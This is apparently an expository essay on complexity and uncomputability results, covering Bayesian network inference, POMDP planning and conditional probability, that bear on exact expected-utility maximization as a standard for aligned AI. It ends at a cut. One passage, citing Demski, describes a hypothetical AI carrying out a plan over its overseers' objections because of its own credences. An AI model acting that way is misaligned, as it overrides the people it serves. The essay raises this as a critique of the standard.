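# Complexity and uncomputability results against exact expected-utility maximization as a standard for AI agents

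## What exact maximization asks of an agent, and the kinds of computational limit

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that serve the people they work for. Decision theory offers one way to make that aim exact, by modeling a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility, which is the sum over all possible outcomes of each outcome's worth times its probability. An ideal AI assistant would then maximize the expected utility of the person it assists. Computer scientists have proved theorems that limit how closely any machine can do this. If conjectures that most of them accept are true, finding the best course of action takes, in general, more computation than any realistic machine could perform. For some kinds of problem, no program can find it at all. These theorems bear on alignment because, under one proposal, an agent counts as trying to serve someone only if it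 does what maximizes that person's expected utility.

### From "trying" to a formula

An agent's principal is the person or group whose interests it is meant to serve. The term comes from economics, where the textbook case is an employer who sets incentives so that an employee will maximize the employer's profit. The incentives matter because employees have desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that misalignment in AI, by contrast, comes entirely from an asymmetry of information between principal and agent, since anyone who could write down the right objective could program it in.

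In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition covers A's motives but not its knowledge or ability. Christiano's model is a human assistant who works as hard as possible for H but may still misread an instruction or miss a side effect. If the assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned. It is trying to do what H wants under that description (the *de dicto* reading), although H does not want it to buy apples, the specific thing it is trying to do (the *de re* reading). An aligned assistant also has to decide whether to ask H which fruit to buy, by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

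Christiano later called the same idea "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He describes his informal definition as "extremely imprecise". Nobody had a settled way to apply words like "intention" or "motive" to a machine. It seems wrong to infer a machine's motive from the objective its training optimized, because evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and few humans aim at it. "What H wants" is even harder to define. Three years after Christiano's definition, Kenton and colleagues (2021) repeated in *Alignment of Language Agents* that researchers did not know how to express an AI agent's intent mathematically.

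Decision theory usually starts with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Theorems by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later by Leonard Savage, show that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of such a function. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe how alignment research adopted this idea in two steps: expected utility became the standard of rationality for AI systems, and alignment with one person came to mean satisfying that person's preferences as far as possible. They reject this view, partly because they doubt that a utility function can represent what people value. The computational objection is that, even given a utility function, it may be impossible for any agent to maximize its expected value.

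Two more terms are necessary before the standard fits into a formula. A credence is the agent's own probability for a claim. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions and observations, so it covers everything the agent would do, including what it would do after surprises. Let *e* range over the situations the agent thinks it might be in, and let *w*(*e*) be its credence in each before it starts. Let *P*(*h* | *e*, π) be the probability that policy π produces the complete history *h* in situation *e*, and let *U*(*e*, *h*) be how good that is for the principal. The expected utility of the policy is

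$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{e} w(e) \sum_{h} P(h \mid e, \pi)\, U(e, h)$$

and the exact standard is the rule that an agent with policy π tries to maximize the principal's utility only if

$$EU(\pi) \ge EU(\pi') \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

Because *U* depends on *e*, the agent can be unsure what its principal wants. Whether H likes apples or oranges, for example, can differ from one *e* to the next. This keeps the *de dicto* character of Christiano's definition. The formula also requires that no other policy do better, and Christiano's text has no such requirement. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, did include an optimal policy in a 2020 definition of intent alignment, which Joe Carlsmith quotes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). But Hubinger's definition requires the best policy for the agent's objective to be aligned with humans, without requiring the agent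 to find that policy. Whether trying requires optimality is a separate question from how much computation optimality would require.

The weights *w* are the agent's credences rather than the principal's, a choice that is open to dispute. Abram Demski argues in *Policy Alignment* (2018) that optimizing human utility by the AI's beliefs can differ from doing what the human would want done. Suppose an AI expects a plan to turn out well, the humans it serves disagree, and there is no time to test who is right. An agent that maximizes by its own credences carries out the plan over their objections. Demski would have the agent judge its actions by both the human's probabilities and the human's utilities. A commenter objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, whatever its owner expects. Demski answered that owners who thought the AI well calibrated about lotteries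 would approve of the purchase anyway. His alternative does not reduce the computation, because the agent would still have to compare policies and would also have to estimate another mind's probabilities.

### Three tasks inside one demand

An agent that meets the exact standard has to do three things, and the theorems about them are different theorems.

An exact maximizer has to hold a prior, the credences *w* with which it starts. Demski points out that even an agent with all the processing power it could use must optimize by some particular prior, because it cannot see the consequences of its actions in advance. A prior over two possibilities is a pair of numbers, but one that gives some credence to every pattern a computer could generate is a far bigger object, and it is not obvious that a machine can hold it.

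It has to update the prior as observations come in. Bayes' rule fixes how: multiply the credence in each possibility by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescale so that the credences add up to 1. When the world itself changes between observations, the agent must allow for that too. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the rule for a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a decision problem whose state changes by chance and which the agent sees only through noisy observations. If *b*(*s*) is the agent's credence that the hidden state is *s*, then after action *a* and observation *o* its credence in the new state *s′* is

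$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\, \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

where *T* is the probability of moving from *s* to *s′* and *O* is the probability of the observation in the new state. The whole distribution *b* is the agent's belief state. If the agent computes it correctly, it can forget the rest of its history, since no further detail about the past would improve its choices.

The agent also has to search for the best policy. Kaelbling and colleagues divide their agent the same way, into one component that maintains the belief state and another that maps belief states to actions. This division helps locate the difficulty, because an agent might update its beliefs quickly and still face an intractable search, or have only two actions to compare and be unable to work out the probabilities that decide between them.

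### Two files and an unreliable answer

A small example involves all three tasks. An assistant must delete one of two files, one that its principal wants gone and one that the principal needs. Deleting the right file gains 10 units of utility, and deleting the wrong one loses 100. The assistant can first ask the principal which file to delete, as often as it likes, but each question loses 1. The principal sometimes mixes up the names, so each answer is correct with probability 85%, independently of the others. The assistant's prior is 50% for each file. The numbers come from the "tiger problem" of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which an agent must open one of two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it, and can listen first.

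With no answer, deleting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. One answer raises the credence in the file it names to 85%, and deleting that file then has an expected value of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5. Two answers that agree raise the credence to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, and the expected value of deleting becomes about +6.7 before subtracting the cost of asking. Deleting has positive expected value only when the credence is above 100/110, or about 91%.

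An answer for one file cancels an answer for the other, so the credence depends only on the lead, which is the number of answers for one file minus the number for the other. This makes it easy to compare policies of the form "ask until one file leads by *k*, then delete it".

| Lead at which the assistant deletes | Credence in that file | Value of deleting, before costs | Average number of questions | Value of the whole policy |
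| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | +9.9 | 5.7 | +4.2 |

The best policy is to wait for a lead of three. Waiting for a lead of four would reduce the expected loss from opening the wrong door by half a point, but add a point and a half in expected penalties for asking questions. In the original tiger problem, the game restarts each time the agent opens a door and later rewards count for less, and the best policy is to stop at a lead of two.

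The calculation treats asking like any other action. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, so the agent asks when asking has the highest expected utility. The formula therefore captures what Christiano wanted an aligned assistant to do about apples and oranges.

It also has some odd results. An assistant that wrongly believes the principal's answers are always correct asks once and deletes the file named. By its own credences that policy is worth 9, the most any policy could achieve, so the assistant meets the exact standard, although the policy is really worth −7.5. An assistant with accurate credences that stops at a lead of two gets 4.0 of an available 5.2 and fails the standard. The first result is in the spirit of Christiano's definition, which allows for mistaken beliefs, while the second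 comes from requiring an exact maximum.

The search was short because only the lead matters. Otherwise one would have to compare policies one by one. If the assistant may ask at most once, it has 6 policies: delete either file straight away, or ask and then choose a file for each of the two possible answers. With at most *t* questions, the number of policies is 2 plus the square of the number for *t* − 1, because the assistant needs a full policy to follow after each answer. That gives 38 policies for two questions, 1,446 for three, about 2.1 million for four and more than 4 trillion for five. Most real problems have more than two hidden states and more than two possible answers. They may not have a compact rule like the lead, and where such a rule exists, it can be large. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening in the tiger problem from 85% to 65%, the agent had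 to wait for a lead of five, and they knew of no general bound on how big such a rule can get relative to the problem.

### Classes of difficulty

The theorems concern methods that have to work on every problem of a given kind, however large, so they could not show that a single problem, such as the two files, is too hard for a computer. They describe how the time or memory the best possible method needs grows with the size of the input. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies this growth, mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. Finding the best policy can be turned into such a question by asking whether, given a description of the agent's options, credences and utilities, any policy has an expected utility of at least some number *v*. For the two files, the answer is yes when *v* is 5 and no when *v* is 6. An agent that could always find and evaluate the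 best policy could answer every question of this form.

Computational complexity theory treats a problem as feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time, and has traditionally treated a problem as intractable if solving it takes exponential time (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computational Complexity Theory*). An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length *n* is at most a constant times some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. This limit must hold in the worst case, which is the slowest input of each length. For an input of length 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

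Six classes cover most of the results about expected utility. All but two of the examples below are about a logical formula, such as "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*)", whose variables can each be true or false.

| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time | Do two given numbers have a common divisor greater than 1? |
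| NP | Yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Does some choice of true and false for the variables make the formula true? |
| #P | Questions about how many such proofs there are | How many choices make the formula true? |
| PP | Yes-or-no questions about whether more than half of the candidate proofs succeed | Do more than half of all the choices make the formula true? |
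| PSPACE | Yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | If two players take turns to fix the variables, can the first player force the formula to come out true? |
| EXP | Yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in exponential time | On a chessboard of *n* by *n* squares, can White force a win from a given position? |

The divisor question is in P because Euclid's algorithm solves it with at most about five divisions for each digit of the smaller number. Problems in NP have solutions that are easy to recognize. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to put together, though a glance shows whether the finished puzzle is right. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity,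 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed list, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than going through all the groups of 300.

The counting classes #P and PP matter here because computing a probability can amount to counting. If a fair coin toss sets each of the *n* variables in a formula, the probability that the formula is true is the number of assignments that make it true divided by 2ⁿ. For example, "*x* or *y*" is true for three of the four assignments, so its probability is 75%. PSPACE matters because planning in an uncertain world resembles a game against an opponent. In both, a good first move leaves a good reply to whatever happens next, and so on down to the last move.

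### What a reduction shows

Complexity theorists compare the difficulty of problems by reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure *f* that turns any input *x* of A into an input *f*(*x*) of B, such that *x* is in A exactly when *f*(*x*) is in B (Computational Complexity, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, 2026). Anyone who can solve B can then solve A by first computing *f*(*x*), so B is at least as hard as A.

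The problem of deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours, with no two neighbouring countries the same colour, can be reduced to satisfiability (the example for NP in the table above). Each country gets three variables, standing for "this country is red", "this country is green" and "this country is blue". The formula requires that at least one of each country's variables is true and that no two neighbours share a colour. It can be satisfied exactly when the map has a proper colouring, and its length grows only in proportion to the number of countries and borders. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore also give a fast method for colouring maps. To show that a problem is hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard *into* it, though people new to the subject often reverse the direction.

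In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin found that some problems in NP, including satisfiability, are ones to which every other problem in NP reduces. Such problems are called NP-complete. According to Fortnow, tens of thousands of them are now known. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for them all. Completeness is defined the same way for other classes, so a PSPACE-complete problem is a problem in PSPACE to which every problem in PSPACE reduces.

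A reduction applied to agents typically turns a hard yes-or-no puzzle into a decision in which the best first action is, say, "left" if the answer is yes and "right" if it is no. An agent that always found the best policy would then solve the puzzle through its first action. So if no efficient machine can solve the puzzle, no efficient agent always finds the best policy. This takes skill because the decision must look ordinary, with a modest number of states, actions and observations, and still encode the puzzle.

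### How the classes are ordered

The yes-or-no classes form a chain:

$$P \subseteq NP \subseteq PP \subseteq PSPACE \subseteq EXP$$

Each link in the chain has a short argument behind it. P lies inside NP because no proof is needed when an algorithm can answer the question unaided. For NP and PP, take any formula φ with *n* variables, add a fresh variable *y*, and consider "*y* or φ". All 2ⁿ choices with *y* true satisfy the new formula, and they are exactly half of all choices, so a majority succeeds if and only if φ has at least one satisfying choice. PP lies inside PSPACE because a machine can try the candidate proofs one at a time, erasing its work after each and keeping only a running count. PSPACE lies inside EXP because, as Esolang's *List of complexity classes* notes, a polynomial amount of memory has only exponentially many configurations. A machine that runs for more steps than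 that has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. The class #P is outside the chain because its answers are numbers, but its power is close to that of PP, since a machine can use the answers to a series of majority questions to find the exact count.

The time hierarchy theorem shows that machines with sufficiently more time can solve problems that machines with less time cannot. It implies that P differs from EXP, so a problem that is complete for EXP has no polynomial-time algorithm. At least one of the four links in the chain must therefore be strict, but nobody has proved which, and Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that P versus NP remains open. The usual belief is that NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time. It no longer includes the claim that NP-complete problems in general need exponential time, because, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential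 Time Refutation* (2026) reports, a new algorithm solves 3-SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, in less than exponential time.

### Undecidable and limit computable

A program with enough time and memory can solve every problem in the chain, but some other problems are undecidable. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program answers it correctly on every input, however much time and memory it has. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. The idea of the proof comes from Alan Turing's 1936 work. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite: it loops for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When run on its own text,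 D stops if and only if it does not stop, so H cannot exist. Reductions can also show that other problems are undecidable, and here the translation need not be fast. If a computable translation turns every halting question into a question about the best policy, then no program can answer all questions about the best policy.

Some undecidable problems can still be solved in a weaker sense. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces an endless series of guesses that eventually settles on the correct value, without ever indicating that it has done so. The halting problem is limit computable in this sense. A procedure can first guess that a given program runs forever, then run the program and change the guess to "stops" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, and the final guess is always right. For a quantity that can take any value, such as a probability, the guesses need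 only converge to the true value, and an observer cannot tell how far off the current guess is. An agent that relied on such a program would have to act on whatever guess it had at the time, and could not in general tell whether the next guess would have changed its decision.

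## Exact Bayesian inference

To update exactly by Bayes' rule, an agent must multiply and rescale its credence in every possibility it considers, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. Fifty yes-or-no facts can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁵. An agent that cannot store a separate credence for each combination needs a compact description of its beliefs. The theorems about exact inference show that, even when this description is short, computing the agent's credence in a single proposition can be very hard.

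### Bayesian networks

The standard compact description is a Bayesian network, or belief network. It is a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows between nodes that never form a loop. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a parent of B. Each node comes with a table of probabilities for its values, with one row for every combination of its parents' values. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, writes the joint distribution as the product of the entries in these tables:

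$$\Pr(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i)$$

Inference means computing a conditional probability Pr(*Y* = *y* | *Z* = *z*), where *Z* is what the agent has observed and *Y* is what it wants to know about.

Suppose an assistant sees someone log in to its principal's account from abroad. The login's two parents in the network are whether the account has been hacked (1% likely) and whether the principal is traveling (20% likely). A foreign login has a probability of 1% with neither, 90% with travel alone, 70% with a hack alone, and 95% with both. To find the probability of a hack, the assistant multiplies the prior probability of each of the four combinations by the probability of a foreign login in that case. The two products with a hack add up to 0.0075 and all four add up to 0.1936, so the probability of a hack is about 3.9%. If the assistant then learns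 that the principal is at home, only the two products without travel remain, and the probability rises to 41%.

Each additional unobserved yes-or-no variable doubles the number of products, although the network grows slowly. If each of 50 variables has at most three parents, the tables have at most 400 rows in total.

### Cooper's reduction

*The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (Cooper, 1990) proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. The proof translates 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or".

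The translation gives each variable of the formula a node with no parents, which is true with probability 1/2. Each clause then gets a node whose parents are the variables in it. The table for a three-variable clause has eight rows, with probability 1 of "true" in the seven rows that satisfy the clause and probability 0 in the other. A chain of "and" nodes combines the clauses. The first node in the chain takes the first two clauses as parents, and each later node takes the previous "and" node and the next clause. The last node is the output. The translation uses a chain because a single "and" node with all *m* clauses as parents would need a table with 2ᵐ rows, and the translation would no longer run in polynomial time.

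The coin flips determine the value of every other node. The output is true exactly when the flips give an assignment that satisfies the formula, and each of the 2ⁿ assignments has probability 2⁻ⁿ. So the output has a positive probability of being true exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

For example, the network for the formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃) and (not *x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₃) has three coins, two clause nodes and one "and" node.

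| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | First clause | Second clause | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| false | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | false | true | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true | true | true |
| true | true | false | true | false | false |
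| true | true | true | true | true | true |

Six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the output is true with probability 0.75. The two clauses share variables and are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives a slightly different number, 7/8 × 7/8, or about 0.766. The error is easy to correct here, but for a formula with hundreds of overlapping clauses, no known general method tracks the dependences without a huge amount of computation.

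An algorithm that did exact inference on every Bayesian network in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. The proof uses only networks with no evidence to condition on, and asks only whether a probability is zero. With 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment, the output is true with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰, which the agent must distinguish from 0. An agent might reasonably ignore such a small difference, but Dagum and Luby later proved that approximate inference is NP-hard too.

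### Inference as counting

The same network can be used to count the satisfying assignments of a formula. If the formula has *n* variables, the count is the output's probability multiplied by 2ⁿ, so exact inference is #P-hard. Kwisthout and de Campos, in *Lecture notes: Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, give a version of the network that works for any formula, with one node for each "and", "or" and "not". They also show that inference is no harder than counting, because a machine can sample a network by choosing values for parents before their children, and the probability of an event is the share of the machine's possible runs in which it happens.

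Counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula can be hard even when finding one is trivial. A formula without negations is true when all its variables are true, but *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) proved that counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is intractable, even when clauses are very short and each variable occurs only a few times. An agent can therefore know immediately that an event is possible but have no feasible way to compute its probability.

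Beliefs expressed in richer languages can be even harder to evaluate. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also toss coins. *Fixed-parameter tractable inference for discrete probabilistic programs, via string diagram algebraisation* (2026) points out that a program whose length is proportional to *n* can return "true" with probability 2 to the power of −2ⁿ. Just writing out that probability in full takes a number of digits exponential in *n*.

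### A bet that requires the count

An agent rarely needs an exact probability to choose an action, since many different probabilities may lead to the same choice. So it matters whether the problem is still hard when the agent only has to choose between two options.

Suppose an agent can accept or decline an even-money bet on the output node for its principal. Accepting gains 1 unit of utility if the output is true and loses 1 if it is false, while declining gains nothing. If the output has probability *p*, the expected utility of accepting is

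$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is more than 1/2. The agent should therefore accept if more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula, which is the question that defines the class PP.

This argument has a small gap when *p* is exactly 1/2, because both choices are then optimal and accepting does not show whether *p* is above 1/2 or equal to it. A fee of 2⁻ⁿ for accepting closes the gap. Since *p* is a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ, accepting is now worth at least 2⁻ⁿ if *p* exceeds 1/2 and at most −2⁻ⁿ otherwise. There is now always exactly one best choice, and it answers the majority question. Because that question is PP-complete for general formulas, choosing correctly is PP-hard. Deciding whether a probability in a network exceeds a given threshold is also in PP, so the problem is PP-complete, as Kwisthout (2007) notes.

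The agent in this example has only two policies to compare and receives no observations, so all of the difficulty lies in its beliefs. The exact standard does not require the agent to have stored a value for *p*. In the standard's formula, the situations *e* are the 2ⁿ ways the coins can land, each with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and the utility of accepting in any one of them is easy to compute. Those weights determine which choice is best, whether or not the agent can add them up. This answers the objection that an agent that has not computed *p* has no credence in the output and so cannot have acted against its credences.

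A series of such choices would reveal the exact count. Suppose someone repeatedly offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 unit if the output is true, changing the price each time. The agent should buy whenever *p* is above the price. There are only 2ⁿ + 1 possible values of *p*, and each decision can halve the range, so *n* + 1 offers are enough to find *p* exactly. An agent that always chose correctly would therefore be as useful for counting as one that reported its probabilities.

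Conversely, choosing the best option can be reduced to inference. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with nodes added for decisions and utilities, and Cooper's *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* shows how to solve such diagrams with algorithms for ordinary networks. One can rescale the utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and add a yes-or-no node that is true with probability equal to the rescaled utility. For a single decision, the best option is then the one that makes this node most likely to be true.

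### Where the bet is easy

The reduction for the even-money bet needs general formulas. The bet is easy for formulas with clauses as short as those in Cooper's proof. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula whose clauses have at most three literals (variables or negated variables). Several earlier papers had asserted that this problem was intractable.

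Clauses that share no variables are independent, and each clause of three literals is true with probability 7/8. Six such clauses are all true with probability (7/8)⁶, or about 45%, so an agent that finds six can decline the bet without looking at the rest of the formula. If it cannot find six, there is a set of at most 15 variables such that every clause contains at least one of them. There are only 32,768 ways to set 15 variables, and each leaves a formula with at most two literals per clause. Counting satisfying assignments exactly is #P-hard even for these formulas, so Akmal and Williams bound the share of satisfying assignments instead. To do this, they look for large groups of clauses that have the same literals in common but no other variables.

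Small changes make this easy case hard. Deciding whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula is NP-complete with four literals per clause, and PP-complete when clauses can be any length. Even with three literals per clause, it is PP-complete to decide whether more than 2^(*n*/3) of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfy the formula, which an agent would need to know before taking a bet at very long odds. The exact standard covers long odds as well as even ones, and an agent that must weigh a small chance of a disaster will face them.

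### Variable elimination and treewidth

The hardness results describe the worst networks, and many useful networks are far from the worst. Consider a chain of 50 yes-or-no variables in which each variable is the only parent of the next, such as the daily state of a machine that may break down or recover overnight. The obvious way to find the probability that the machine works on day 50 is to add up all the possible histories, of which there are more than 10¹⁴. But the state on day 3 depends on day 1 only through day 2, so the sum can be rearranged:

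$$\Pr(x_3) = \sum_{x_2} \Pr(x_3 \mid x_2) \left[ \sum_{x_1} \Pr(x_2 \mid x_1)\, \Pr(x_1) \right]$$

The bracketed term is a table with two entries, one for each state on day 2. Once the agent has computed this table, it can drop day 1 and move on to day 3. This method, called variable elimination, takes 49 rounds for the chain, each with a table of four entries.

Elimination requires a lot of computation when removing a variable joins many others in a single table. Suppose each of 50 components may be faulty, and an agent has the results of an unreliable test on every pair, 1,225 tests in all. To eliminate the first component, the agent has to multiply the 49 tables that include it, and the product is a table over all 50 components. Starting with another component does not help, because every component is tested with every other.

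| | Chain of 50 variables | 50 components with a test for every pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rows in the network's tables | 99 | 4,950 |
| Treewidth | 1 | 49 |
| Entries in the largest table during elimination | 4 | 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵ |

Treewidth measures the difference. To find it, one draws a line between any two parents of the same node and ignores the direction of the arrows. One then eliminates the nodes one at a time, connecting each node's remaining neighbors to one another before deleting it. The width of an elimination order is the largest number of neighbors any node has when it is deleted, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any order. With yes-or-no variables and treewidth *w*, the largest table under the best order has 2^(*w* + 1) entries.

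The order in which an agent eliminates variables can greatly affect the size of the tables it needs. In a network with one disease and 49 symptoms that depend only on it, an agent that eliminates the symptoms first never needs a table with more than four entries. If it starts with the disease, it creates a table over all 49 symptoms. Finding the best order is NP-hard, though *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* (2024) notes that good heuristics exist. Given a good order, the most widely used exact method computes the probabilities of all *n* variables in two passes, in time proportional to *n* times an exponential function of the width.

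*Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) traces the role of treewidth to work by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter in 1988, and says it has remained a determining factor for exact algorithms since. For any fixed treewidth, inference takes time linear in the size of the network. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag) reports that engineers therefore try, as a rule of thumb, to give every variable few parents. The rule is not a guarantee, since each test in the example above has only two parents. The same paper's theorem that no algorithm handles arbitrary networks of large treewidth efficiently assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted.

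A designer could make exact inference tractable by giving an agent only beliefs of low treewidth. This would be allowed under the exact standard, which is defined relative to the agent's own credences, however crude they are. But the agent would have to ignore any real dependences that do not fit. A diagnostic assistant that treats symptoms as independent given the disease can update exactly and still be badly overconfident, because it counts two symptoms that share a cause besides the disease as independent evidence.

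### When no program can update

A program with enough time can do inference in any of these networks by listing all the combinations. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, show that inference can be impossible even with unlimited time when an agent observes a real number with infinitely many digits. They call a joint distribution computable if a program that can toss coins can generate samples from it to any accuracy. For some computable distributions of two quantities, no program can compute the distribution of one given the other.

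The ordinary formula for a conditional probability divides by the probability of the observation, which may be zero when the observation is an exact real number. The formula is then undefined. A more general definition covers such cases, but it does not provide a way to calculate the probability.

A simple example shows that exact Bayesian inference can be uncomputable. A short program tosses a fair coin and then generates a number between 0 and 1, digit by digit. On heads, it picks a fraction at random from a list of all fractions in that range, with lower probabilities further down the list. On tails, it picks a number uniformly from the whole interval. An agent that sees the number should be certain of heads if it is a fraction and of tails otherwise. But a program can read only finitely many digits before it answers, and any finite string of digits is the beginning of both fractions and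 other numbers.

That conditional probability jumps between 0 and 1 in every interval, however small, which might explain the failure. The main construction of Ackerman and colleagues removes nearly all of these jumps. It numbers all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and picks a program *N* at random, with each number one-fifth as likely as the one before. It then generates the binary digits of a real number *X* while running program *N*, one step per digit. As long as the program keeps running, each digit is a fair coin toss. The digit at the step where it halts is 0 with probability 2/3, and all later digits are fair again.

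Sampling *X* never requires knowing whether program *N* will halt. To produce the next digit, one only has to check whether it has halted yet. Working backward from *X* to *N* is another matter. Let *d*ₙ(*x*) be the density of *X* at *x* if *N* = *n*. It is 1 if program *n* runs forever. If the program halts, it is 4/3 or 2/3, depending on whether *x* has a 0 or a 1 at the biased position. By Bayes' rule,

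$$\Pr(N = k \mid X = x) = \frac{5^{-k}\, d_k(x)}{\sum_{n} 5^{-n}\, d_n(x)}$$

Multiplying the sum in the denominator by 3 and writing it in base 5 gives the digits 3*d*₀(*x*), 3*d*₁(*x*), 3*d*₂(*x*) and so on. A digit is 3 if the corresponding program runs forever, and 2 or 4 if it halts. If *k* is a program that obviously runs forever, the numerator is known. An agent that could compute the conditional probability to any desired accuracy could then work out the denominator, read off these digits one by one, and solve the halting problem for every program. The digits of *x* do not help, since random digits do not enable a program to solve the halting problem.

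The conditional probability is still limit computable, like the halting problem, because the agent can correct the digits as it sees programs halt. Ackerman and colleagues also give a version of the construction in which the conditional probabilities change with *x* without jumps or corners but are still uncomputable.

These results rule out a universal procedure for updating on exact real numbers, which designers of probabilistic programming languages might have hoped for. They matter much less for an agent with physical sensors. Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning is computable when the observation comes from a discrete set of values that each have positive probability, such as finite strings of digits, and when independent noise with a bounded, computable density blurs a real-valued measurement. In the discrete case, the agent can generate samples from its joint distribution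 until one matches its observation, and keep that one. But if the observation had a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, as any particular string of 100 random bits does, finding a match takes 2¹⁰⁰ attempts on average.

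## Planning for a fixed number of steps when the state is hidden

The bet on a Bayesian network was hard only because the agent's beliefs were hard to compute. Most agents act more than once and learn something between actions, and for them finding a policy can be the hard part.

### The model in full

Written out in full, a POMDP consists of finite sets *S* of states, *A* of actions and Ω of observations, the probabilities *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) and *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) that appear in the belief update, and a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. A planning problem adds an initial belief state *b*₀ and a horizon *k*, the number of steps over which reward counts. The agent wants the policy with the largest value of

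$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

although it sees only its own actions and the observations. This is the expected utility in the exact standard, with total reward as the utility.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. A robot can move east or west, but 10% of its moves go the wrong way, and a move that would take it off the end of the row leaves it where it is. It can recognize the goal, but the other three squares look the same. Suppose it gives those three squares a credence of one third each and moves east. After the move, but before it observes anything, its credences in the four squares are 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. If it then does not see the goal, its credence in the third square falls to zero and the others become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal,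 the robot is 74% sure that it is on the last square.

The assistant that must delete one of two files, A or B, faces a POMDP with three states: "A is unwanted", "B is unwanted" and "done".

| Action | Next state | Observation | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | Same as before | The name of the unwanted file with probability 85%, otherwise the other name | −1 |
| Delete A | Done | Either name, 50% each | +10 if A is unwanted, −100 if B is |
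| Delete B | Done | Either name, 50% each | +10 if B is unwanted, −100 if A is |

In the state "done", every action has a reward of 0 and changes nothing. The meaningless observation after a deletion is there only because the model requires an observation at each step.

### Counting the policies

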